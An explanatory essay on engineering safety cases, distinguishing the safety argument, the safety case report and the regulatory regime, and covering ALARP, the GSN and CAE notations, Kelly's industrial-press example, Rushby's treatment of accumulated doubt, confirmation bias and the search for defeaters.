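# Safety cases as argument, as document and as regulatory regime

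## Three things called a safety case

A safety case shows that a hazardous system is safe enough to operate, and the people who build or run the system must supply it. The practice began in the British nuclear industry. Operators of offshore oil platforms, chemical plants, railways, warships and military aircraft later adopted it, as did engineers who write safety-critical software, and some researchers now propose it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. People in these fields use the term for three things: the reasoning that shows why a system is safe, the written report that sets out that reasoning, and the body of law that requires a company to submit such a report to a regulator.

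In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), Tim Kelly, an engineer at the University of York, gave a clear example of the confusion. He listed the headings that safety standards expect in a report, then warned that a company can have a document called the Safety Case and still have no safety case. He meant a document the first time and a compelling argument the second. He knew from reviewing real documents that their writers often neglected the argument.

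Giving the three things separate names removes the contradiction. A *safety argument* is the reasoning that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. It succeeds if it is sound, meaning that the evidence is true and the claim follows from it. The claim follows in a weaker sense than it would in a mathematical proof. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) explains that safety arguments are mostly inductive, so good evidence makes the claim probable but never certain. A reviewer therefore has to ask how strongly the evidence supports the claim and what could undermine it.

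A *safety case report* is the document that presents the argument and its evidence to a reader, often a regulator. It succeeds if readers can follow it and the people who run the plant use it. A report with a good argument can still fail, for example because the operating limits are scattered across forty appendices and the shift supervisor has never opened the file.

A *safety case regime* is a body of law under which operators must make the case for safety to a regulator, who assesses it and then audits the site against it. In some regimes, an operator may not start work until the regulator has formally accepted the written case. A regime succeeds if it lowers risk across the industry it covers. Judging this requires accident records and some idea of what would have happened under different rules, because reading the safety cases is not enough.

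### How the published definitions differ

Published definitions divide along these lines, though seldom cleanly. Kelly wrote for engineers who construct arguments. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, came from Adelard, a London consultancy that constructs and assesses safety cases. The Ministry of Defence's definition, which Kelly quotes, comes from its ship safety handbook, JSP 430. Andrew Hopkins, an emeritus professor at the Australian National University, wrote *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012) for American regulators two years after the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. A presidential commission had recommended something like the North Sea approach, and Hopkins thought little had come of this partly because Americans misunderstood the term "safety case".

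| Source | Definition | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | It should communicate "a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" for acceptable safety in a particular context | Argument |
| Bishop and colleagues | "A documented body of evidence that provides a convincing and valid argument" | Report, with an argument in it |
| Ministry of Defence ship handbook | "a comprehensive and structured set of safety documentation" | Report |
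| Hopkins | "an argument made to the regulator", who must accept or reject it | Argument, within a regime |

Even Kelly's wording is inconsistent. He acknowledges that most people think of the safety case as a report, and something that communicates an argument is presumably not the argument itself. But he also holds that the safety case exists "above all" to communicate an argument, and concludes that without the argument there is no safety case. Bishop and colleagues instead define the safety case as evidence that provides an argument. The rest of their paper, however, is almost entirely about how to construct arguments, so their approach is closer to Kelly's than their definition suggests.

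The ship handbook's definition is different in kind. After the words in the table, it lists what the documentation should refer to: safety arrangements, analyses, compliance with standards, acceptance tests, audits, inspections, feedback and provision for safe use. Neither "argument" nor "claim" appears in it. A shipbuilder could satisfy the definition by assembling a binder with something under every item, without explaining why those items together make the ship safe.

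Kelly notes that some standards distinguish the safety case as a "logical concept" from the physical document. In the logical sense, asking whether a system has a safety case is the same as asking whether it is acceptably safe. A dangerous machine therefore cannot have a safety case in this sense, even though it can have a long safety case document.

Hopkins adds a regulator who must accept or reject the case. The company must show the regulator how it identified its hazards, how it assessed the risks and why it chose one control over another. An engineer's private reasoning, however good, is not a safety case in this sense. In 2014, a contributor to the System Safety mailing list took the legal reading further in a thread headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. The contributor wrote that offshore and railway safety cases are different things, because one covers pipes and drills and the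 other covers rails and locomotives, so the term has at least two meanings in English law alone. That doesn't seem to follow, since a term can apply to different equipment without changing its meaning. The contributor made a better point about the railway regulations of 2003, which prescribed what a railway safety case had to include. Where the law lists the required contents, a document that omits one is legally inadequate, even if its reasoning is excellent.

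The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Britain, published its current guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, in June 2026. The guide opens its definition with "a structured argument, supported by evidence", which is the first sense. The next sentence applies the term to "the totality of the documentation" that a company develops to demonstrate safety, and to any part of it that the company submits. About a page later, the guide includes a remark by Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Ladbroke Grove rail inquiry, about what safety case *regimes* should encourage. Inspectors who know the field will move between these senses without trouble, but a finding that "the safety case is inadequate" could mean that the reasoning fails or that a document is missing, and a company would need to fix these problems in quite different ways.

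Other writers have tried to fix the vocabulary. Habli and Kelly (2007), in *Safety Cases*, treated the argument as something that engineers embed in one or more documents, including the Safety Case Report, and held that the integrity of the whole depends primarily on the quality of the reasoning and the trustworthiness of the evidence. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on automated vehicles, notes that people often use "safety case" and "safety assurance argumentation" interchangeably. It uses "safety case" for the argument together with the documents it refers to, and places both the argument and the safety case under the wider heading of an *assurance case*, the general term for a structured argument with evidence about any critical property, such as safety or security. Yet using "safety case" for both the argument and the document is still normal more than twenty years after Kelly's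 warning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for frontier AI, describes the safety case both as an argument and as a "through-life document".

Patrick Graydon, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, wrote about this disagreement in 2017, in a two-page paper called *The Many Conflicting Visions of "Safety Case"* and a companion paper on schools of thought in safety argumentation. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) draws on both. People disagree about what a safety case is, how to use it and who uses it. Two engineers may agree that the safety case is the argument and still differ over whether it exists to help designers think or to help an assessor decide. Habli and colleagues ask, for example, whether simulations that engineers run to explore a hazard are part of the safety case or an input to it. Anyone who wants to know what safety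 cases cost, or whether they work, has to decide that first. Citing Graydon on the wide range of benefits that advocates promise, Habli and colleagues also ask whether the different schools are recommending compatible things, and whether a single safety case could deliver all the benefits at once.

### The terms of risk regulation

A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, such as gas under pressure or a reactor core that needs cooling. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Engineers can lower a risk by making the event rarer or by limiting its consequences. The risk that remains, called the *residual risk*, is never zero, so the definitions include words like "acceptably" and "adequately". Kelly points out that safety also depends on context, because almost anything is unsafe if someone uses it in the wrong way, and he invites readers to try arguing that a house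 brick is safe.

The *duty holder* is the company or person legally responsible for safety. A duty holder may hire consultants to write its report, but it remains legally responsible.

In Britain the duty is usually to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or *ALARP*. Under the leading interpretation, as Hopkins explains, a company must adopt an effective precaution unless its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In an invented example, a plant has a one in a thousand chance each year of a fire that would do £50 million of harm, counting deaths and injuries at some agreed value. The expected loss is £50,000 a year. A second fire pump would cost £1 million and halve the chance of fire, saving £25,000 a year, or £500,000 over its twenty-year life. The pump would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company must buy it unless it can show that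 a cost of twice the benefit is grossly disproportionate.

No statute fixes the ratio, and Hopkins calls "gross disproportion" as vague as the phrase it interprets. Courts therefore look to good industry practice. A company that falls short of it will struggle to defend itself, but one that meets it can still be prosecuted, because a better method may have been reasonably practicable.

*Prescriptive regulation* states which measures a company must take. *Goal-setting regulation* states what the company must achieve, and leaves it to choose the measures and justify them. Kelly describes prescriptive rules as a safety argument that a third party has already made, so a company that complies relies on that party's reasoning. Bishop and colleagues think this works well in stable industries, where the code draws on long experience. It works less well when technology changes faster than the code.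 Someone then has to make a new argument, and goal-setting law gives that task to the company, as the duty holder.

A dispute between BP and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), recounted by Hopkins, shows the difference in practice. In late 2009 OSHA proposed $87 million in new fines for BP's failure to reduce certain risks at its Texas City refinery, the site of an earlier disaster. Part of the dispute concerned relief valves, for which the American Petroleum Institute had published a performance standard as a "recommended practice". BP said it would meet the standard in new installations but not in existing ones, because a recommendation was not mandatory. OSHA called the standard generally accepted good engineering practice. BP replied that it could hardly be generally accepted when existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it. Hopkins argues that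 BP's case would have failed under an ALARP duty, because the court would have asked whether BP had done all that was reasonably practicable, not whether a particular rule applied.

The contrast is one of degree. Hopkins insists that safety case regimes keep some prescription. For example, regulations can specify which incidents an operator must report, and once an operator has named a technical standard in its own report, the regulator can hold it to that standard.

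### From Windscale to the argument notations

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* presents the practice as a response to three British accidents: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works, which killed 28 people, and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167. Habli and colleagues trace it to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* dates its formal introduction to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act, under which Britain still licenses nuclear sites. Flixborough turned attention to chemical plants, and after Piper Alpha, Lord Cullen's inquiry brought the approach offshore. In Kelly's reading, the industries involved in Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash, also in 1988, had safety standards and were not ignorant of safety, but designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they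 had thought it through systematically. The argument in safety cases remained mostly implicit until the 1990s, when researchers at York and at Adelard made it explicit, building on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 analysis of how people support claims in ordinary reasoning. York's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Adelard's claims-argument-evidence notation both let engineers draw an argument as a diagram, from the main claim down to the test results.

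### Whether each can exist without the other two

An argument can exist without a report, at least for a while. *Safety Case Development*, a study of industrial practice, found that extracting the argument from the documents it examined always required annotation and cross-referencing. Often a convincing argument did emerge, but the reader had to find it. The study also found that a project's safety case tended to depend on a few key people who knew design assumptions that the documents left out. Their reasoning may be sound, but an outsider cannot check it, and the company loses it when they leave. An argument does not need a regime either. Bishop and colleagues recommend the same structure for business-critical systems, where there may be no safety regulator to convince.

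Reports without arguments are common, if Kelly's experience is typical. He describes documents with hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables but almost nothing on how these relate to the safety objectives, so readers have to guess. Companies and public bodies also produce reports outside any regulatory regime for safety cases. American process-safety rules in 2012 required companies to analyse their hazards and plan controls, but no regulator judged the plans before work began. Britain's Royal Air Force approved a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft internally, with no outside regulator to challenge it.

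Of the three, only the regime depends on another, because a regulator needs a document to accept or reject. But it can operate without a sound argument. Hopkins warns that many jurisdictions have passed safety case legislation and assumed that was enough. Companies then submit reports for approval, which becomes a formality unless officials have the expertise to question the reasoning.

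## How a safety argument is built

Engineers usually build a safety argument from the top down. They state what they want to show about the system and work out which smaller claims would together establish it. They keep dividing these claims until a test result or an analysis can settle each one. The reasoning that connects the claims is easy to leave unwritten, and engineers can use the terms of Toulmin's model of argument to describe it.

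### Toulmin's model and the two notations

In one of Toulmin's examples of ordinary reasoning, Peterson is a Swede, almost no Swedes are Roman Catholic, and so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. The conclusion is the *claim*, and the fact that Peterson is a Swede is the *data*. The generalisation about Swedes is the *warrant*, which justifies the step from data to claim. "Almost certainly" is a *qualifier*, which shows how strong the step is. *Backing* is support for the warrant, here perhaps a census. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the step fails, such as Peterson's parents being Polish Catholics.

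Researchers at York first tried to apply Toulmin's model directly to industrial safety cases. According to the REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. The researchers therefore created GSN by combining Toulmin's ideas with the goal hierarchies that software engineers used for requirements. In both GSN and Adelard's claims-argument-evidence notation (CAE), the claim of one step can serve as data for the step above it, so engineers can build a large argument from single steps.

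The table below matches Toulmin's parts of an argument to the two notations. It draws on Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), a technical report from the research institute SRI International, and on the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines GSN.

| Toulmin | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim |
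| Data | Solution (a reference to evidence) or a supporting goal | Evidence or sub-claim |
| Warrant | Strategy | Argument, with a written justification |
| Backing | Justification | Backing |
| Rebuttal | Assumption that the exception does not arise, or an explicit challenge | Side-warrant, which states the conditions for the step to hold |
| Qualifier | None | None |

GSN also has a *context* element, which defines terms or points to documents such as a design description. GSN and CAE differ mainly in emphasis. CAE users write more about why each step holds, while GSN users rely more on the diagram's structure and may join a goal directly to its sub-goals with no strategy between them.

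Neither notation has a qualifier, though Rushby thinks every step of an argument that falls short of strict proof should have one. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether an arrow means "implies" or "suggests". The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group takes the stronger reading, in which the author asserts that the sub-goals, if true, are sufficient to establish the goal. It also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

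### Kelly's press, step by step

Kelly illustrated GSN with the control system of an industrial press, a machine that can trap an operator's hand.

The engineer begins by defining the system and its context. Kelly's argument covers the control logic of the press and leaves out its guards, its brakes and the training of its operators. In GSN, context attached to a goal applies to everything beneath it, so a vague definition at the top makes every lower claim vague. In another of Kelly's examples, a car braking system, the engineer has to define both the system and "normal operation" before arguing anything.

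The top claim comes next, and it has to be a statement that could be true or false, so "control system testing" would not qualify. Kelly's top claim is that the control system logic is fault free. This is narrower than a claim that the press is safe, because faultless logic could still be driving a press with a worn brake. An argument that the whole machine is safe would need this claim as one branch among several.

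The engineer then lists the hazards. Kelly attaches a list of identified software hazards as context, and two of them appear in the argument. The press might close unintentionally, or it might open unintentionally after the "point of no return" in its movement, past which releasing the controls no longer stops it.

Choosing a strategy means deciding how to divide the top claim. Engineers often divide it by hazard, but they can also divide it by component, operating mode or environment, and each division works only under certain conditions. Rushby gives the example of a system that must respond within 10 milliseconds and has three parts that take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. This division works because times add up, provided that the mechanism joining the parts takes no more than the remaining millisecond. But showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe would not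 show that the aeroplane is safe.

Kelly used two strategies for the press, with five sub-claims between them:

- **The control system meets all its safety requirements.**
  - If the controls jam on, the press halts.
  - If the operator releases the controls before the point of no return, the press aborts its operation.
  - If any single component fails, the press halts and a klaxon sounds.
- **The identified software hazards are absent.**
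  - The press can open unintentionally after the point of no return only if a component fails.
  - The press can close unintentionally only if a component fails.

Under GSN's rules, the top claim needs both strategies. The requirements limit the harm that component failures can do, and the hazard claims rule out other causes.

The last links attach evidence. Two further claims connect the requirements to the controller's state machine, a model of the controller's possible states and the events that move it between them. The first is that the machine's "failure" transition covers a button signal that stays on, and the second is that its "abort" transition covers a button signal that goes off. The state machine itself is evidence, as are black-box tests, in which engineers operate the system and watch what it does without looking inside.

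Kelly cites a fault tree for unintended closing and a set of tests aimed at the same hazard. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, here a hand trapped in the press because of a command error, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Each combination that is just enough to cause the event is called a *cutset*. If every cutset includes a failed component, the analyst has found no way for the event to happen when all the components work.

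The engineer should also record assumptions along the way. Kelly's diagram shows none, although its argument depends on them. The klaxon requirement covers only single failures, so anyone who relies on it for the safety of the press must assume that two components will rarely fail together. The hazard strategy also depends on the assumption that the list of hazards is complete.

### What a missing warrant costs

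Kelly's diagram links the claim about unintended closing directly to the fault tree and the test results. The reader has to supply the warrant, which must be something like "the fault tree includes every way the controller could command the press to close."

Without that warrant, the reader still knows that each combination in the tree involves a failed component and that the press behaved properly in the tests, but can no longer infer that the press closes unintentionally *only* when a component fails. Suppose the controller misreads a button signal that arrives while it is restarting. If the analyst never thought of this, it would be missing from both the tree and the tests. The claim about closing would then lack support, and so would the hazard strategy and the top claim. The logic might still be fault free, but the argument would no longer give the reader a reason to believe it.

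In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid traced how a challenge to one item spreads to every claim that rests on it. In one of their examples, a buzzer in British train cabs warns the driver of a danger signal. The safety argument assumes, perhaps without stating it, that drivers will heed the buzzer. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on. The argument then no longer holds, even though the equipment and the documents haven't changed. An engineer who had written the assumption down could check it against how drivers behave.

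Unwritten links also let two readers accept the same diagram for different reasons. Rushby found a gap of this kind in the GSN standard's example argument, which supports the claim that a control system is acceptably safe with two sub-claims. The first is that engineers have dealt with all the identified hazards, and the second is that they developed the software to an integrity level that suits those hazards. An integrity level is a grade of how rigorously software is developed, so the second sub-claim describes a method, and nothing in the argument connects it to a particular hazard. Rushby moved the software claims beneath the fault trees for individual hazards, where a software failure would matter. He also noticed that the example treats three hazards one by one and ignores what happens if they occur together.

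### How doubt accumulates

Even when every link is sound, small doubts about the sub-claims add up. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that a top claim needs ten sub-claims, and that a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the reviewer's confidence that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Sub-claims are often not independent, because the same team or the same test equipment may stand behind several of them. A lower limit holds in any case. Each sub-claim has a 5% chance of being false, and the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of those chances, so

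P(all ten true) ≥ 1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50.

The reviewer's confidence that all ten sub-claims are true can be at most 95%, reached when they are either all true or all false. To guarantee at least 95% confidence that all ten are true, however they depend on each other, the reviewer would need 99.5% confidence in each.

Rushby takes the summing rule from Ernest Adams's work on probability logic and uses similar figures to show the effect of one weak claim. Ten sub-claims at 99% give about 0.90 by either method. If one of them drops to 50%, the result falls to 0.46 under independence, with a lower limit of 0.41. Both figures are lower than if all ten dropped to 95%. Adding more sub-claims also lowers the result, and a hundred independent ones at 99% give only 0.37.

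These figures measure confidence that every sub-claim is true. The top claim could be true even if a sub-claim were false, because the press might be safe for some other reason. Rushby himself calls both methods too crude and pessimistic to measure confidence in a real argument. On the other hand, the calculation treats the reasoning as certain, so it leaves out the possibility that the top claim is false even though every sub-claim is true.

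Rushby therefore wants engineers to confine all doubt to the lowest claims in the argument. They would accept each of these claims if the evidence for it passed some threshold, and every higher claim would have to follow from its sub-claims, as in a proof. He reasons that an engineer who knows what is missing from a step should add it as another sub-claim, and that one who does not know cannot estimate how large the gap is. In the press argument, engineers would add the sub-claim "the list of software hazards is complete", with the hazard analysis as its evidence, so that a reviewer could see the doubt even though it would be no smaller.

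Some philosophers of science would object that no list of conditions is complete. A metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature, but not if something rigid encases it or someone is hammering one end flat, and the exceptions have no obvious end. Rushby replies that calling every step uncertain gives a reviewer nothing to act on, whereas a reviewer can check a definite list for missing conditions. That is a good reason to write the conditions down, but it does not show that engineers can do so for a large system. Rushby concedes that nobody yet knows whether his proposal is feasible.

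### Arguments without a regulator, and arguments nobody recorded

None of these steps needs a regulator. Designers can use a safety argument among themselves, and it is most useful before the design is final. Kelly gives the example of British Nuclear Fuels' Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield. The designers developed their first design into a firm proposal before passing it to the company's safety department, and its hazards were so serious that nobody could make a convincing case for it. An expensive redesign, again completed before anyone considered the safety case, had other serious problems. The company got a design it could defend only on the third redesign, when it made the safety case part of the design requirements.

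An industry can also rely on an argument that nobody has written down. Developers of aircraft software generally follow a guideline called DO-178C, which American regulators accept as one way of meeting their airworthiness rules. It lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and fewer for less critical software. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes writing such standards as constructing a generic safety case for a whole class of systems. Committee members debate what evidence to require, and presumably have reasons for their choices, but they generally do not formulate or record the argument.

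The missing reasons matter when a developer wants to use a different method. Under DO-178B, the previous version, a developer could replace a required method with another that met the same intent, but for most objectives nobody had stated the intent. One objective requires engineers to derive tests from the software's requirements and show that those tests exercise the branches of the code to a demanding standard. Rushby points out that, besides making testing thorough, this checks that the requirements are about as detailed as the code, since otherwise the tests could not reach every branch. It also exposes code that the tests cannot reach, which may do something nobody asked for. A substitute that tested just as thoroughly could lose both benefits, and an inspector with only the text of the objective might not notice.

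In his 2015 report, Rushby tried to reconstruct part of the argument behind DO-178C. He proposed that seven objectives about the software's high-level requirements were meant to show that these requirements correctly represent the system requirements, leaving nothing out and adding nothing. Two of the objectives match the two halves of that claim, although one has a title about tracing software requirements back to the system and an explanation that seems to describe tracing in the other direction. The other five, such as a check that the requirements suit the target computer, seemed to be there to increase confidence.

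Rushby knew from experience why someone might want the check on the target computer. He had worked on a project to change the software that chose which thrusters the Space Shuttle fired. Many months into the review, the team discovered that the Shuttle's old computers could not run the specified calculation in the few milliseconds available.

A standard and an explicit argument for one system make different things easy to check. With a standard, an inspector can readily establish whether the developer has met each objective. Many experts have debated the objectives, and the industry has long experience of using them. But the inspector cannot easily check whether the objectives suit an unusual aircraft, because the standard does not record the reasons for them. With an explicit argument, a reviewer can see why each piece of evidence is there, whether it fits this particular system, and which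 claims would be undermined if it were wrong. But the reviewer also has to judge whether the reasoning is sound, and an argument made for a single system gets far fewer reviewers than an industry standard. This is Rushby's largest concern about such arguments. He recommends that committees write standards as argument templates, which developers would adapt to their own systems.

The safety record gives the standards some support. In 2011, Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error, though this was before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. He gave some of the credit to the industry's slow pace of change, its experience and its careful investigation of accidents. The record is therefore evidence for the standards and these other factors together, and it cannot show that the unrecorded argument is sound.

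### Looking for objections during construction

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Richard Hawkins of York proposed a way to find missing warrants and assumptions earlier. His method starts from Kelly's six-step procedure for GSN, which follows much the same order as the press example, but the engineers stop after each level of the argument. They look for significant challenges to what they have just written, decide how to answer each one, and change the argument or the system before going down another level. Independent reviewers then look for challenges that the engineers missed, which helps to counter confirmation bias. Once the system is in use, its operators watch for evidence against the argument.

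Hawkins demonstrated the method on a simplified insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the argument divides this claim by hazard into low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. He raised five challenges at that first level.

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Argue separately that the document is reliable, from the engineers' competence, reviews and document control |
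| A user may modify the pump | Reject the challenge, because tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Users may not follow the user's guide | Show through training records and audits that they do |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete | Argue that the hazard analysis was thorough, and set up a system for reporting new hazards |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions | Add the hazard to the list and a new claim to the argument |

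The challenge about an incomplete list applies equally to the press, though Kelly's diagram does not state it. The responses also show why Hawkins separates three kinds of argument. The *risk argument* contains only claims about what causes or prevents a hazard. *Confidence arguments* give reasons to trust items in the risk argument, such as the design document. *Operational arguments* cover how people use and maintain the system. Without this separation, material about staff qualifications and document control would make the claims about insulin harder to find. Separating the arguments also shows which evidence does not exist yet, since nobody can audit how patients use a pump before they have it.

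Hawkins would also keep a record of rejected challenges, outside the main diagram but available to readers, so that a reviewer can see that the authors considered tampering and why they dismissed it. Hawkins devised both the argument and the challenges himself, so the pump example shows how the method works but not whether engineers who follow it find more faults than those who use Kelly's six steps alone. He left trials on more complex systems, and by independent developers, to future work.

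## Objections to safety arguments and the evidence on them

Engineers who follow Hawkins's method look for flaws in their own argument as they build it. They may not do this well, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Critics of safety cases, including Nancy Leveson of MIT, call this *confirmation bias*. Two other problems are that an argument made for a single system is hard to judge, and that the numbers engineers attach to arguments can mean less than they seem to. All three problems would exist even if nobody filed a report or no regulator read it.

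### Confirmation bias

Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998) defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes or expects. Engineers can do both. Calikli and Bener observe in *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers* that testers may try to make a program run when they should be trying to make it fail. Someone testing Kelly's press might jam the controls only in the ways the designers planned for, so that every test would pass and the safety argument would look stronger.

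Reviewers have a similar weakness. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and rated them weaker. In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (Wolfe and Kurby, 2016), people read one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence, and those who already believed a claim were more likely to judge the argument for it sound. An assessor who expects a system to be safe might judge its safety argument just as leniently, although engineers have training and colleagues to correct them.

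In *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, Andersen (2018) reanalysed a simulator study of five crews of licensed nuclear operators, who faced situations that their procedures did not fully cover. The operators showed confirmation bias, and the procedures made it worse. They were running a plant rather than writing a safety argument, but the result counts against the idea that expert training or written procedures are enough to prevent the bias.

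Not everyone accepts that confirmation bias affects reasoning so widely. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list, Ladkin (2014) cited a study in which the bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. If that holds generally, the bias does more harm when engineers choose evidence than when they check whether a conclusion follows from it. Another message in the thread argued that assessors should be equally prone to the bias whether or not the documents they review count as a safety case. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames safety arguments in particular, but the bias remains a problem.

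Chris Hobbs, an engineer at BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other safety-critical products, suspected that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) contributes to confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reported an experiment on whether the notation engineers use influences the structure of their argument. Hobbs later described the result as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias. This is plausible, since an engineer using GSN writes the conclusion first and then looks for support. But GSN could make the bias worse without being its main cause, since engineers who write in prose usually know what conclusion their employer wants too.

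One reply is that safety engineers already spend much of their time looking for danger. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) points out that people who draw a fault tree are trying to show that there are hazards, so the evidence they pass to the argument's author is less one-sided. This should help with the list of hazards, but it helps less when the author later decides which results to cite and whether they are enough.

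The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) proposes that safety case authors argue for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system, much as a court hears a prosecution and a defence. An author who showed that a system was not yet safe enough would have succeeded, because the duty holder needs to know that. The group also warns that authors who have spent years on an argument may dismiss a growing number of failures in service without proper consideration, because the failures contradict an analysis they have already finished.

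### The search for defeaters

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) require anyone building an argument to search for objections to it, which they call *defeaters*. They distinguish two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of the press closing by itself. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the engineers ran their tests on last year's controller, the results may be accurate but show little about this year's.

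To find undercutting defeaters, Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to ask whether they would have seen the same evidence if the claim were false. They borrow a measure of this from the philosophy of science. If P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence *e* when claim *c* is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it when the claim is false, the weight of the evidence is

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)].

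The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that fits either case, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer is already 90% sure a controller is reliable. A reliable controller would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and an unreliable one would pass it 60% of the time. After a pass, Bayes' rule raises the engineer's confidence only from 90% to 93%. Most of that confidence preceded the test, though 93% would look impressive in a report. The weight leaves out the engineer's prior belief and measures only what the test contributed, which here is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. If an unreliable controller would pass just 5% of the time, the weight would be about 0.89.

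Bloomfield and Rushby seldom want engineers to calculate such numbers. They think the question is useful by itself, and give the example of a claim that a system passed N tests. An unreliable system would also eventually pass N tests if the testers ignored its failures. The engineers therefore have to claim more narrowly that the system passed N tests in succession and that nobody observed any other failures. They also have to ask how the testers knew that each result was correct.

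The search ends when the engineers have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. To look for doubts the engineers missed, a company could ask a second team to write a *counter-case*, an argument that the system is unsafe. The second team has the easier task because it needs only one good defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a team working entirely independently might structure its argument so differently that its objections don't apply to the original.

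By 2020 the ideas behind Assurance 2.0 had been used to train several groups of engineers and managers, "with some success", and in research projects with regulators and industry. The evaluation of counter-cases was left until people were using the method. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applied defeaters to self-driving systems and described managing them in a changing argument as an open topic. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) used automated reasoning to analyse arguments written in this way, and repeated the claim that looking for defeaters reduces confirmation bias. Software can make the search easier to record, but testing the claim would require comparing engineers who search for defeaters with engineers who do not.

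*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports BlackBerry QNX's own experience of preparing six safety arguments for its operating system between 2010 and 2016. For each one, the company drew a GSN diagram for the auditors and built a probability model for its own engineers. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 version, the company switched to *eliminative argumentation*, in which engineers list reasons to think the system is unsafe and then try to eliminate each one. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier work had missed. They fixed some at once. Others needed changes to the company's processes and led to thirteen formal requests for the certification body to accept a plan for fixing a problem later.

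One of the problems concerned static analysis, in which software checks code without running it. Programmers had to publish the results whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years the safety engineers had asked whether people followed this rule, and the programmers had said yes. In 2018 the engineers instead asked whether anyone could think of a time when they had not. Some programmers then said it had bothered them for a while that authors did not always publish new results after revising code a reviewer had sent back.

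The count of twenty problems is weak evidence for the method. The report comes from the company that adopted the method, there was no comparison group, and another careful review of the same product might have found problems whatever method it used. Hobbs says that ordinary audits could have found the examples he describes. The programmers' answers are more persuasive, because people who knew about a fault did not mention it until someone asked the question the other way round. This also suggests that much of the benefit came from the wording of the question, which a company could change without adopting a new notation.

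Engineers who are asked to raise doubts may still judge them unfairly. QNX's engineers eliminated most of the doubts they raised, probably rightly. But Edwards and Smith's results suggest that people work harder to refute an unwelcome argument than a welcome one, so an independent reviewer should look first at the list of eliminated doubts. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group found no reliable remedy for such biases in the sources it consulted, and settles for advice such as asking colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?"

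### Arguments made for one system

A company could avoid some of these difficulties by not writing a new argument. Wassyng, Maibaum, Lawford and Bherer objected in *Software Certification: Is There a Case against Safety Cases?* (2010) that engineering relies on agreed, prescriptive methods, and that a new argument for each system is hard to judge. Habli and colleagues treat this as a credible rival theory, in which engineers might do more good by putting the effort into detailed standards for each domain and following them.

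The comparison with older branches of engineering has some merit. A structural engineer checking a floor beam can look up the loads to assume, the formula to use and the margin to leave, and a second engineer will usually reach the same answer. Two competent reviewers of a safety argument can disagree about whether a hazard is missing or how much evidence is enough, and they have no code they can use to resolve the disagreement.

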